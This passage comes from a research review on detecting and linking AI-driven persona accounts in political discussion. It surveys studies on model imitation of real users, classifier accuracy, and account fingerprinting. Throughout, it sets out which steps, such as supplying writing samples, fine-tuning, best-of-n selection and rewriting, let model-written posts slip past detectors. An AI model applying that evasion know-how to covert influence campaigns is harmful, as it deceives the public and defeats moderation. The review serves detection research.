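If a description leaves too much of the model's own style in the text, an operator could supply writing samples instead, as the Iranian operator did with the activist's Telegram posts. Imitation studies have measured how much samples help.

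In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) gave GPT-4o samples of a real person's writing and asked it to rewrite someone else's text in that person's style. They used emails from the energy company Enron, text messages and tweets, and tried four kinds of prompt. The simplest was a single-sentence request. Another had GPT-4o first write its own instructions for imitating the person. A third gave it a checklist of features such as punctuation and misspellings. The most elaborate had it draft several plans and versions and vote for the best.

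The researchers used six verification methods, including LUAR and a version of the impostors method, to compare GPT-4o's imitations with the target's genuine writing. They converted each score into a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive when the evidence favours a single author and negative when it favours two. Most of the ratios were negative whichever prompt GPT-4o had received, and no elaborate prompt was consistently better than the single-sentence prompt. The evidence against a single author was strongest for imitation tweets and weakest for imitation emails. AdHominem's ratios were often close to zero, and therefore inconclusive.

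Some methods were better at rejecting GPT-4o's imitations than texts by other people. On the emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejections was 69% higher for imitations than for genuine texts by the wrong author. Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o's imitations had a more varied vocabulary than the target authors' own texts and less of the repetition typical of an individual. They suggest that LUAR may have been detecting machine writing in general rather than the absence of the target's habits. The varied vocabulary also complicates the idea that machines write too uniformly, although variety within one text is different from variance between posts.

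The experiment was artificial in some ways. For each type of writing, GPT-4o rewrote the same source text for every target author, and the source text for tweets was a string of unrelated tweets. The researchers had also removed emojis from the messages and tweets, and capital letters from the tweets, so the results don't reflect whether GPT-4o could copy these habits, which are among the easiest to copy.

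Text can also fail to pass for a particular person's writing without still sounding like GPT-4o. An invented persona has an easier task than an impersonator, because it has no genuine writing to match and only has to stop resembling the model.

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) reported much more successful imitations of some kinds of writing. The researchers gave each of six models five samples of an author's work and a summary of another text by the same author, and asked it to write that text. Verification models, which were right 88% to 91% of the time on human writing, then compared each result with the original. As a check, the researchers also gave four of the models only the summary. The table shows how often the verifiers judged that one author wrote both texts.

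| Type of writing | Five samples | No samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Reddit posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

The news and email results are weak evidence about style, since models that had seen none of the author's writing passed nearly as often. This is probably because the summary gave them the same content as the original. For the four models tested with and without samples of the author's writing, the samples raised the pass rate by only about 2 to 3.5 percentage points for news and about 11 for email. They raised it by 6 to 13 points for Reddit and 7 to 11 for blogs.

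Shared content probably also explains why the two studies got such different results on Enron emails. Wang and colleagues compared texts with the same content, whereas Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite an unrelated text and masked the subject matter for three of their six methods.

Raising the number of samples from two to ten made little difference to verification, but the choice of samples strongly affected the results from GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text. It classified 11% of the imitation Reddit posts as human when Wang and colleagues chose the samples at random, and 52% when they chose samples about as long as the original. A small change to the prompt can therefore hide some signs of machine writing without much improving the imitation of a particular author.

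Both studies used only prompting. An operator with an open-weights model and 8,400 posts by one person could instead fine-tune the model on those posts, and these results can't be used to predict how well that would work.

### Which habits instructions can change

Instructions most reliably change the features of a text that they specify. The editorial personas in *LLMpedia* specified a point of view, and the vocabulary of the articles shifted to match. Olejnik's personas specified a politics and a tone, and the judge found both in most replies. If an operator also specifies formal features, such as sentence length or capitalization, those should change too.

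Other habits will tend to stay with the model, partly because an operator may not know what they are. Few people would think to tell GLM-4 to stop writing that things "resonate deeply". Knowing the habits isn't always enough. GPT-4o failed to pass for the people it was imitating even when it had worked out its own instructions from their writing. A simpler example is the 300-character target, which the models missed at very different rates.

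An investigator should therefore expect an account's politics, tone and favourite subjects to come mainly from its instructions, and its stock phrases and the length of its posts to depend more on the model. There is less evidence on function words, because Roytburg and Ippolito removed them from the word counts and Saeed and Razniewski did not compare models.

The balance between persona and model also depends on which personas an operator writes, so no single value of η² can describe every operation. Personas that differ only in occupation and home town will get nearly all of their style from the model and will be hard to tell apart. The persona will explain much more of the stylistic variance if one of them writes in fragments and capital letters.

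### When the model's style misleads

An investigator who groups accounts by similarity of wording may end up with one group per model, with an operator's personas and honest users in the same group. The same method could split a single operation into two groups if it runs one persona on two models.

Operators may switch models by choice, or because a provider retires a model or bans their accounts. Olejnik notes that OpenAI removed its GPT-4.5 preview model in July 2025. After a switch, the persona would keep its politics and subjects but lose the old model's stock phrases. Semantic features could help an investigator keep track of it. In the simulated network, these features identified 83% of personas even though five models had played them. But the same features would also group together real campaigners who care about the same issue.

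When a new model appears, the true author of a text may again be missing from the list of candidates. Roytburg and Ippolito tested their classifier on new personas but not on a new model. Dietrich's classifier has an "unknown" class, but the training data included labelled examples of it, so it does not settle whether the classifier can handle a new model. Dietrich says that DeepSeek's developers trained it on the output of OpenAI's models, and that the classifier might therefore mistake DeepSeek's texts for GPT's.

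Fine-tuning can make even a familiar model hard to recognise. An investigator who collected samples from the ordinary GPT-4o might not have matched them to the Zurich team's fine-tuned version.

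## Telling persona-driven replies from human replies

An investigator may be able to tell that a language model runs an account without knowing which model it is. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) used nine open-weights models to imitate real users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, then trained a classifier to separate the imitations from what the users had written. Unlike Olejnik, they had human replies for comparison.

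### Nine models imitating real users

Eight of the nine models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and came from the Apertus, DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The ninth was Llama 3.1 70B. The models imitated 250 X users, 492 members of the forum r/politics and 59 groups of similar Bluesky accounts, each treated as one user. Pagan and colleagues took 20 real replies from each user. For each reply, they showed the model the post it answered and asked for a one-sentence reply in that user's style. The prompt described the user's interests, manner and usual topics, much like a persona in a system prompt. GPT-4o had written these descriptions from the users' earlier replies.

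The BERT-based classifier trained on equal numbers of human and machine replies, so guessing would be right half the time. On replies held back from training, it was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. These replies were probably shorter than any text in AVShift, but the task was easier than telling two people apart, because the classifier trained on many replies from one model and only had to learn what they had in common.

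The design also gave the classifier advantages that an investigator might not have. It was trained on output from the same model it was tested on. The human examples were a random selection of the users' other replies, not answers to the same posts, so differences in subject may account for some of the accuracy.

To learn which features distinguished the models' replies from people's, Pagan and colleagues trained a second classifier on countable features. A toxicity score, which estimates how hostile or insulting a text is, was among the most useful features for nearly every model on all three platforms. The numbers of hashtags and emojis also helped on X, while reply length and word length were more often useful on Reddit and Bluesky. In a separate comparison of 194 topics and emotions, models and people differed in how much positive emotion, affection and optimism they expressed. On Reddit,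 they also differed in how much they wrote about politics, aggression and power.

Some of these clues might disappear with a political persona. The models in this study imitated ordinary users, and an operator who asks for aggression and sarcasm, as Olejnik did, may well get more hostile replies. Nobody has checked whether the hostility in such replies resembles that in human replies.

Base models were harder to detect than assistant versions. Size made no clear difference, since Llama 3.1 70B was no more human-like than models a tenth as large.

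### Why describing a persona did not help

Pagan and colleagues then tried to make the replies harder to recognise. They compared a bare request for a reply with setups that added, in turn, the persona description, examples of the user's writing, related posts by the same user, and fine-tuning. Finally, they had each model write 20 replies and used a classifier to pick the one that looked most human. With all these steps combined, the BERT classifier's accuracy fell to between 70% and 80%.

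The persona description did not contribute to that fall. For most models, adding it to the bare request left accuracy unchanged or raised it slightly. Adding examples of the user's writing lowered accuracy by about 2 to 6 points, and adding related posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Pagan and colleagues suggest that models need concrete cues, which an abstract description can't supply. A model told that someone is "sarcastic" may produce its own standard version of sarcasm.

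If this holds for invented characters, personas built only from a description, like the ones in Olejnik's template, are the easiest to detect. By contrast, the Iranian operator who gave Claude thousands of an activist's posts was using the kind of material that makes replies harder to detect.

Even the lower figure is well above chance, but it would be a poor basis for accusing anyone. At 75% accuracy, with errors divided evenly, the classifier would mistake one human reply in four for a machine's. Hashtags and emojis became less useful for detection after the changes, and average word length became the best single feature on all three platforms. Toxicity remained useful, especially on X and Reddit.

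### What human-likeness costs in meaning

The replies that looked most human were not the closest in meaning to the users' real replies. Pagan and colleagues measured closeness as the cosine similarity between semantic embeddings of the model's reply and the user's own. The table gives the median cosine similarity for all models. The last two rows both use the best prompts and differ only in how the researchers chose among the 20 replies.

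| Method | X | Bluesky | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona description only | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Most human-looking of 20 replies | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Closest in meaning of 20 replies | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

Choosing the most human-looking of the 20 candidate replies and choosing the one closest to the user's meaning gave the same reply 5% to 10% of the time, and chance alone would give 5%. Pagan and colleagues call this a trade-off between competing aims, but their figures suggest that the two qualities were close to unrelated among the candidates. Choosing a reply for one quality only gives up the chance to choose it for the other.

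An operator who publishes only the replies that look human would find it harder to stay on message. Suppose every reply must say that data centres raise household electricity bills. If a quarter of a model's replies look human enough, a quarter make the point clearly, and the two traits are independent, only one reply in 16 does both. The operator can post much less, accept replies that make the point less clearly, or publish replies that a classifier will recognise more easily.

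The size of this trade-off for an operator is unknown, because the study measured how closely replies matched what real users had said. An operator needs a reply to stay on message, which it can do without resembling the real user's. The models also had to guess what the user would have said, whereas an operator can put the message in the prompt. A better test would score whether each reply made an assigned point, and compare the scores of replies that did and didn't pass as human.

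### When the model has been fine-tuned

For *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) collected 1,000 human tweets on each of 11 contentious subjects, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine, all written before March 2022. GPT-4o summarised the topic and stance of each tweet. The researchers then put this message in a prompt and had four models write a new tweet expressing the same stance: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. They used each model in its ordinary form and in versions fine-tuned on social media posts.

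The best detector was a RoBERTa classifier trained on tweets from the same model it was tested on. It was 99.9% accurate on tweets from the ordinary GPT-4o but 71.6% accurate on tweets from a fine-tuned version.

Detectors without that training did far worse. GPTZero's score fell from 94.5% to 49.4%, which is no better than guessing. A classifier trained on text from the ordinary GPT-4o scored 50.5% on text from the fine-tuned version. A similar classifier might have missed nearly all the comments written by the Zurich team's fine-tuned GPT-4o.

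Pagan and colleagues, by contrast, found that fine-tuning had mixed effects and sometimes made replies easier to detect. The choice of models explains part of the difference. All four of Dawkins's models were assistants, and assistants also benefited most from fine-tuning in Pagan's study. The replies that became easier to detect came mainly from base models, which had less of an assistant's style for fine-tuning to remove.

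The two studies also measured fine-tuning against different baselines. Dawkins and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models given only a topic and a stance, whose tweets were almost perfectly detectable. Pagan and colleagues added fine-tuning after examples and related posts had already removed many of the clues. They also used data from three platforms and trained models to imitate particular users, while Dawkins and colleagues used general posts and tested only tweets. Pagan and colleagues found imitations hardest to detect on X.

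The two studies differ least in their detectors, since both used similar classifiers with full access to the model's output. Their detection accuracy was also similar, at 72% to 86% on Dawkins's fine-tuned models and 70% to 80% on Pagan's best imitations. However, they disagree about which step makes a reply harder to detect.

### From one reply to a whole account

A classifier that is often wrong about single replies may be reliable about an account, because chance errors cancel when an investigator averages many scores. If the scores of human and machine posts follow bell curves of equal width, and the errors are independent, the AUC for an average of n posts is

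AUCₙ = Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(AUC₁))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and AUC₁ is the figure for one post. A single-post AUC of 0.72 would become about 0.995 with 20 posts.

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3n and Qwen3 235B imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, using a persona and, in half the conditions, the user's past messages. Their best classifiers had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.97 on single messages from the resulting dataset, but only about 0.72 on tweets by real bots from 2023. Averaging scores over 20 messages per user gave an AUC of about 0.97.

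Averaging over many posts can't remove an error that recurs in every post. If someone's ordinary writing resembles a model's, each new post makes the investigator more confident, wrongly, that a model runs the account.

An average also doesn't show how the scores are distributed. Suppose one account has ten posts that all score 0.5, and another has five that score 0.1 and five that score 0.9. Both average 0.5, but the first account seems to have a consistent source, while the second might belong to a person who sometimes pastes chatbot text, or to an operator who writes half the posts by hand.

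*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that runs two existing ones, Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR, on every tweet by a user. Both measure how predictable the words are to a language model. For each of the two, TRACE-Bot records the user's mean score, standard deviation, highest and lowest scores, and share of tweets above a cut-off. It combines these figures with the user's profile details and the order in which the account posts, retweets and replies.

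TRACE-Bot classified 98.46% of accounts correctly on the Fox8-23 dataset and 97.50% on BotSim-24. Both datasets are old by the standards of language models. The bots in Fox8-23 were active on Twitter in 2023, and researchers found these carelessly run accounts because their posts revealed that an AI had written them. The bots in BotSim-24 came from a 2024 simulation. Some of the human accounts in Fox8-23 were collected between 2017 and 2019, so a classifier could partly be distinguishing between periods of Twitter.

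The writing also contributed little to these results. When Wang and colleagues gave the system only the tweet scores, its accuracy was 82.2% on Fox8-23 and 79.5% on BotSim-24. With only the profile data, it was 98.5% and 99.0%, at least as good as the full system. Katyal (2026), in *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, similarly found that account age, follower counts and similar features contribute most to detecting bots. The TRACE-Bot results also don't show whether uniformity is a useful clue, because Wang and colleagues removed all the tweet statistics together, without testing the standard deviation separately.

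*Decoding AI Authorship* (Alsadhan, 2026) gives more direct evidence on uniformity. Alsadhan asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to write tweets in the style of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, 3,000 per model for each man. A BERT classifier distinguished these from real tweets with 95% to 97% accuracy, and a classifier using only eight measures of style reached 84% to 96%. The most useful measure in nearly every comparison was perplexity, which is high when a text's words are hard for a language model to predict.

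The real tweets had higher perplexity, and it varied much more from tweet to tweet. For Obama, the middle half of the tweets covered a range of 56 points, compared with 8 to 20 for the imitations. For Trump, the range was 60 points, compared with 13 to 23. Some of that gap arises because the models' scores were lower overall, but a gap remains after dividing each range by the median. The resulting ratio is about 0.9 for both men and between 0.4 and 0.7 for the models.

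This is close to the comparison that Olejnik's proposal needs, and the result favours the proposal. However, the models wrote only about economics and healthcare, while the real tweets were not limited to those topics, so subject matter could explain part of the difference. More than one person may also have written for each politician's account, which would make its tweets more varied than an ordinary user's.

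### How well people do

People are much worse than trained classifiers at this task. In *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), 203 participants saw pairs of Reddit conversations about the same post, one real and one generated by GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B, and had to pick the real one. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better against GPT-4o (66%) than against Llama 3 (56%), and longer conversations did not make the task reliably easier.

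The models were told only to behave like Reddit users and were given no personas. Most of the best-performing participants said they relied on style, particularly a lack of sarcasm and humour or an overly polished tone. An operation can instruct its personas to be sarcastic, so those clues may be less useful for detecting them. The participants also knew that one conversation in each pair was artificial, a warning that people reading a real thread don't get.

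Results from whole conversations can't be compared with Pagan's results from single replies, but Dawkins and colleagues tested people and machines on the same kinds of tweets. People were right about 61.2% of the time with the ordinary GPT-4o and 53.9% with the fine-tuned version. The best classifier was right 99.9% and 71.6% of the time. Its advantage came from its training examples. GPTZero, which did not have those examples, did no better than people on tweets from the fine-tuned version.

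### People who draft with AI

The human writers in most of these experiments posted before chatbots were common. A detector must now classify comments by people who use a model to correct, translate or write them, and the measured error rates for such comments vary enormously.

The detector in *SnapJudge* (2026) separates human text, human text polished by a model, and text written by a model. On peer reviews of scientific papers, it classified 90% to 100% of the model-written reviews as AI-generated, but at most 3% of the polished human reviews and none of the unpolished ones. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports a similarly low error rate for GPT-4o as a detector, which misclassified about 5% of human articles after Llama 3 70B had polished a tenth of the text.

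Other detectors flag far more. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that the commercial detector Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human abstracts that a model had lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. A Pangram flag isn't necessarily a mistake here, because Pangram has a category for lightly assisted writing and these abstracts belong in it. But a moderator who treats every flag as evidence of a fake account would be wrong about all of the flagged authors.

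Posts that a chatbot writes from a person's notes are harder to judge than posts it only polishes. The woman who campaigns against a data centre might give a chatbot three angry notes about her electricity bill and post the paragraph it returns. The opinion would be her own, though the model would have written nearly every word. A detector that catches 90% or more of machine-written text should correctly flag her post as machine-written, but the style of the paragraph can't show that a real person asked for it because of her own bill.

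Nobody knows how common persona-driven replies are in political threads. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that "LLM-assisted" comments were longer and more predictable than human ones and used more passive verbs. But the study labeled comments as assisted if a detector rated them among the 30% least human. The share of assisted comments was therefore fixed in advance, and the detector's error rate can't be measured from these comments without independent knowledge of who used a model.

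### Non-native writers

Concern that detectors misclassify non-native writers' work goes back to a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that seven detectors misclassified as AI-generated more than half of a set of essays from an English test for non-native speakers, but were almost perfect on essays by American schoolchildren. The misclassified essays had low perplexity, probably because their writers used a narrower range of expressions. Using ChatGPT to improve the essays' vocabulary made the detectors less likely to flag them.

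In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, using 135,389 pairs of an original and its professionally edited version. For manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which ChatGPT could hardly have influenced, the false positive rate on the originals ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. Binoculars flagged almost none, MAGE 16.7%, Fast-DetectGPT 25.2%, RADAR 88.3% and GLTR 99.9%.

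TRACE-Bot depends on two of the detectors that did badly here, Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR. It learns its own boundaries from their scores, so it would not necessarily flag a quarter or more of non-native users. But something other than who wrote the text evidently affects those scores. Human editing also changed the detectors' results, raising Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate to 31.6% and lowering MAGE's to 7.6%.

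Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers, so these rates do not show that detectors treat non-native writers worse than native ones. A detector that flags 99.9% of academic papers would probably flag most native speakers' papers too. The manuscripts were also long, with a median of 950 words. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a report by Turnitin, a seller of detection software, that its false positives differed between native and non-native writers only on texts under 300 words, and nearly every political reply is that short.

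### People whose style has moved towards the models'

Someone who reads a lot of machine-written text may begin to write like it without using a model. A detector's error rate for such people is the hardest to measure, because researchers would have to be sure that the writing involved no model.

The available figures don't separate people who used a chatbot from people who write like one. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged 14.9% of original abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Some of those authors had probably used a chatbot, and others may only have sounded like one. Park and colleagues found that professional editing changed detectors' scores less after ChatGPT appeared. For example, editing lowered MAGE's average score by 0.130 before ChatGPT and by 0.031 after. The later manuscripts may already have been closer to the models' style before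 editing, either because people had come to write that way or because they had used AI.

A proper estimate would require people to write under supervision and compare the results with their earlier writing. The evidence on autistic writers has a similar gap. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* describes only anecdotal evidence that readers and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for a machine's.

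### Which models the evidence covers

The main experiments on social media text used models that are now one or more generations old:

| Study | Source of the machine text |
|---|---|
| Pagan and colleagues | Nine open-weights models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 |
| Dawkins and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 1B |
| Bouleimen and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B |
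| Alsadhan | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Trokhymovych and colleagues | Gemma 3n, Qwen3 235B |
| Wang and colleagues | Bots from 2023 and a simulation from 2024 |

The most capable of these is probably the July 2025 version of Qwen3 235B. Dietrich's study included newer models but compared them with one another, not with people. No published study appears to have repeated Pagan's test, or run a similar one, with the leading models of 2026.

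The results of such a study are hard to predict. Pagan found that a larger model was no more human-like and that training as an assistant made replies easier to detect, so more capable models may not write more like people. But newer models may follow detailed style instructions more closely, and the persona descriptions that did nothing for Llama 3.1 might work better with them.

Detectors would also have to work on text from models that were not in their training data. The 2025 PAN competition tested this on essays, fiction and news, and also included imitations of particular authors and attempts to disguise machine text. *StylOch at PAN* (Ochab, Matias and colleagues, 2025) describes a purely stylometric entry that counted words and grammatical patterns and was trained on more than 500,000 texts. Its AUC was 0.96 on the main test set, which had no disguised texts, but 0.79 in the final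 evaluation, where it flagged 13.1% of human texts and missed 20.1% of machine texts. The best entry flagged 9.4% and missed 10.8%.

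## Linking accounts that run on the same instructions

A detector of machine-written replies will flag every account that relies on a model, no matter who runs the account. An investigator has to compare the flagged accounts with one another to find those that belong to the same operation. Researchers were already comparing accounts to find people who had more than one before language models could write the posts.

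### Duplicate accounts run by people

Some people fake support in Wikipedia disputes by running extra accounts, which editors call sockpuppets. Administrators rule on suspected cases, and their rulings give researchers labelled examples. *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (2013) describes a collection with 305 confirmed cases and about 180 comments per case. An early classifier that used 239 linguistic features was right 68% of the time, according to *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019).

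*Doppelgänger Finder* (Afroz, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that scores how closely each account's writing resembles every other account's, then combines the two scores for each pair. On blogs, 90% of the links it proposed were correct, and it found 94% of the true ones. On forums where criminals trade stolen data, the figures were 85% and 82%. Linking was easier when a person's accounts covered similar topics.

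In *Hi Doppelgänger* (2019), Pennekamp, Henze and colleagues adapted this program to news comments of 50 to 1,000 characters, a range that includes most political replies. To choose a threshold, they split known accounts in two and looked for the value that best reunited the halves. This may make the task look easier than it is, because someone writing from one account has no reason to disguise half their comments. Afroz and colleagues had found that methods developed on split accounts were less accurate on real duplicate accounts.

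*Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (Raszewski and De Kock, 2025) accounts for possible disguise by training on one account in each group and testing on the others. The system adapts a general model of sockpuppets to each case. Its positive identifications were more often correct than those of a model trained on all the cases at once.

Behaviour can be a better clue than writing. *An Army of Me* (Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) studied 3,656 sockpuppets in nine comment communities, including those of CNN and Breitbart. Given one sockpuppet, the classifier distinguished its partner from an ordinary user with an AUC of 0.91, and activity features alone gave 0.86. But Kumar and colleagues had identified the sockpuppets as accounts that posted from the same internet address in the same discussions within 15 minutes. One activity feature was the number of threads that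 two accounts shared, so the selection method accounts for part of the 0.86.

*Determining Individual Origin Similarity (DInOS)*, by Kingsland, Fortin and colleagues (2019), separated accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency from ordinary Twitter accounts with an F1 score of 0.96. Despite its title, the paper left the linking of one person's accounts to future work. The ordinary tweets came from July 2019, years after many of the Russian ones, so the classifier could have used differences in the news to tell them apart.

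All of these methods rely on writing habits that a person carries from one account to another. Personas run by the same language model all share that model's style, so a useful test has to compare personas that use the same model but different instructions.

### One model, different instructions

In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested whether someone who sees only two conversations can tell if the same agent (a model combined with a system prompt) took part in both. They call this fingerprinting, but authorship researchers call it verification.

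GPT-5.2 wrote 20 system prompts, each describing a manner of speaking, such as "concise", "formal and polished" or "cheerful and upbeat". Six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, played each role. A "detective" agent, run on a small Qwen model, held ordinary conversations with them on 70 topics. Most topics involved customer service, such as booking a flight or returning a damaged item, and most of the rest involved trying to persuade a friend or colleague.

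White and colleagues trained their classifiers on pairs of conversations from 15 of the prompts and tested them on the other five. Both conversations in a pair were on the same topic, so the classifiers could not use the subject to identify a match. In half of the test pairs, both conversations came from the same agent. In the rest, they came from the same model under two different prompts, so the classifiers could not rely on the model's general style either. Matching agents this way is harder than telling models apart, which a separate classifier did with 98% accuracy.

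The best method was a cross-encoder, a neural network that reads both conversations together. Unlike a style embedding, it can compare a phrase in one conversation directly with a phrase in the other. White and colleagues based theirs on ELECTRA, a language model originally trained to spot words that another model had replaced.

| Method | What it compares | AUC from one pair |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Number of shared words | 0.590 |
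| Random forest | Differences in word use, punctuation and length | 0.680 |
| StyleDistance | Style vectors | 0.686 |
| MPNet | Vectors from a general text embedding, trained for this task | 0.752 |
| ELECTRA cross-encoder | Both conversations together | 0.768 |

Reading the conversations together helped only slightly, since MPNet scored within 0.016 of the cross-encoder. The cross-encoder also worked on unfamiliar models, with an AUC of 0.75 when White and colleagues trained it on three models and tested it on the other three.

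An AUC of 0.768 is far too low to link accounts without other evidence. At a cut-off that wrongly linked different agents 9.5% of the time, the cross-encoder found only 37% of the true matches. With fifty conversations per agent, it found 76% and wrongly linked different agents 7.3% of the time. Even a 7.3% error rate would overwhelm an investigator with false links if they compared every account on a platform with every other.

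The test also used only five sets of instructions: "tactful and diplomatic", "motivational coach", "reflective and thoughtful", "playful yet capable" and "adaptive". These allow ten pairings on each model. Some are close in meaning, and "adaptive" tells the model to match the user's tone. Personas with stronger or more varied voices might be easier to separate.

### Short conversations

White and colleagues ran several smaller tests on GPT-4.1 nano. The AUC was 0.871 with three agent turns, 0.815 with the first two, and 0.688 with the first alone. It was 0.623 with only the second turn and 0.606 with only the third.

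A persona that replies once to a stranger's post produces something like a single turn, so the single-turn figures are the most relevant to political replies. Even these may overstate how well linking would work on a model whose output changes less in response to its instructions. In another experiment, a classifier told two known prompts apart with 97% accuracy on GPT-4.1 nano, the highest of the six models, but only 78% on gpt-oss-20b.

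The length of each turn mattered less than the number of turns. Limiting every turn to 50 tokens, or roughly 40 English words, gave an AUC of 0.892, compared with 0.921 at 150 tokens. Several replies as long as Olejnik's could therefore contain enough evidence to be useful, even if a single reply does not.

Accuracy also declined over the course of long conversations. The AUC was 0.880 for three-turn extracts from the start of 24-turn conversations and 0.775 for extracts that went beyond the sixth turn. Persona drift would explain this, but agents may also reveal more about their instructions when opening a conversation than when settling the details of a refund.

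### What fifty conversations are worth

The AUC rose from 0.768 to 0.83 with five conversations per agent, and to 0.943 with fifty. This supports White and colleagues' claim that their method improves with more data, but the gain is much smaller than fifty separate pieces of evidence should provide.

The formula for averaging posts, which assumes bell curves of equal width and independent errors, gives a benchmark that White and colleagues did not calculate:

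AUCₙ = Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(0.768))

Since Φ⁻¹(0.768) is about 0.73, five independent conversations would give Φ(1.64), or 0.95. Solving the formula for n gives the number of independent conversations equivalent to each reported result.

| Conversations per agent | Reported AUC | AUC if independent | Equivalent number of independent conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.768 | 0.768 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.7 |
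| 50 | 0.943 | above 0.999 | 4.7 |

By this measure, fifty real conversations were worth fewer than five independent ones.

Part of the loss comes from the way White and colleagues seem to have combined the results. An appendix gives nearly the same AUCs for a majority vote, in which each pair of conversations counts as a yes or a no, and a narrow yes counts as much as a confident one. At their threshold, about 75% of matching pairs and 39% of the others got a yes. With those rates, five independent votes would give an AUC of about 0.88 instead of 0.95, which accounts for more than half of the shortfall at five conversations. But fifty independent votes would still give more than 0.999, so voting explains almost none of the shortfall at fifty.

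The rest probably arises because conversations with one agent repeat the same evidence. Suppose the instructions "tactful and diplomatic" and "reflective and thoughtful" make a model behave almost identically. If the cross-encoder mistakes a pair of conversations, one from each agent, for a match, it will tend to make the same mistake with the next 49 pairs.

If the scores for any two agents have a correlation of ρ with one another, n conversations are worth

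n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A correlation of only 0.2 reduces fifty conversations to 4.6, close to the figure in the table. It also sets a limit, because the expression can never exceed 1/ρ, or 5. The AUC would then stop at about 0.95 however many conversations an investigator collected. The fit is rough, since the same correlation predicts 0.89 at five conversations, and voting could account for the lower reported figure.

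White and colleagues also list decision thresholds with much better error rates. One finds 96% of matches from fifty conversations and wrongly links 5% of the other pairs. Those rates imply an AUC of about 0.99, so they may come from an easier test. Even so, when the rates for one and fifty conversations are compared under the same assumptions, fifty conversations are again worth about five.

Posts from a political account may be even more repetitive than these conversations were. An account that answers 400 posts about electricity bills will keep returning to the same prices and grievances. Its four-hundredth reply will add little to a comparison with another account, and an investigator who multiplied 400 likelihood ratios as if they were independent would be far too confident in the result. The investigator would do better to choose replies on varied subjects, and to use accounts with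 known instructions to measure how much each additional reply helps.

### Content or style?

To see whether an operator could hide the link, White and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to rewrite everything the agents said without changing the meaning or the facts. The AUC fell by 0.10, but with ten pairs of conversations it was still 0.94. That test used GPT-4.1 nano, so the 0.94 is not comparable with the 0.943 from fifty conversations on all six models. White and colleagues suggest that the cross-encoder "relies more on underlying content than style".

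Removing all punctuation lowered the AUC by at most about 0.02, and StyleDistance, a style embedding, did much worse than MPNet, a semantic embedding. Roytburg and Ippolito similarly found that semantic embeddings identified personas far better than a style embedding did.

Both conversations in every pair had the same topic, so "content" here probably means what an agent does within that topic. A motivational coach will encourage someone who wants a refund, while a diplomatic assistant will try to calm them down. Rewriting changes the wording of the encouragement but doesn't remove it. The rewritten turns may also have kept roughly their original length, which is a feature of style, so the test does not completely separate style from content.

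The distinction between content and style matters more in politics. Content survives rewriting better than style does, but honest people are also more likely to have it in common. If the cross-encoder links two accounts because both blame data centres for high bills and turn every argument into an attack on the governor, it might have detected a shared persona despite the operator's attempts to disguise the wording. But it might also have linked two real campaigners who had read the same leaflet.

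An operator may find it more effective to change the instructions than to rewrite the replies. White and colleagues made variants of five prompts and trained classifiers to distinguish them from the originals. The classifiers distinguished a prompt from its summary with nearly 99% accuracy, but from a paraphrase with less than 80%. They were trained on examples of both versions, so the results do not show how well the cross-encoder would do, but they suggest that cutting a persona's description to a sentence or two changes its behaviour considerably. A detector could then correctly classify two accounts as having different instructions even though one operator runs both.

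### Airline assistants and scammers

White and colleagues also tested the cross-encoder on agents whose prompts they did not know. They collected 50 conversations with each of five airlines' public chat assistants, then replaced the airlines' names, destinations and flight codes. When they also removed the first turn, the AUC was 0.867 from a single comparison and 0.927 from a vote over fifty. By the calculation above, those fifty comparisons were equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

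Telling the airlines' assistants apart was easier in some respects than telling apart two prompts on the same model, because each airline has its own rules and booking system and may use a different model.

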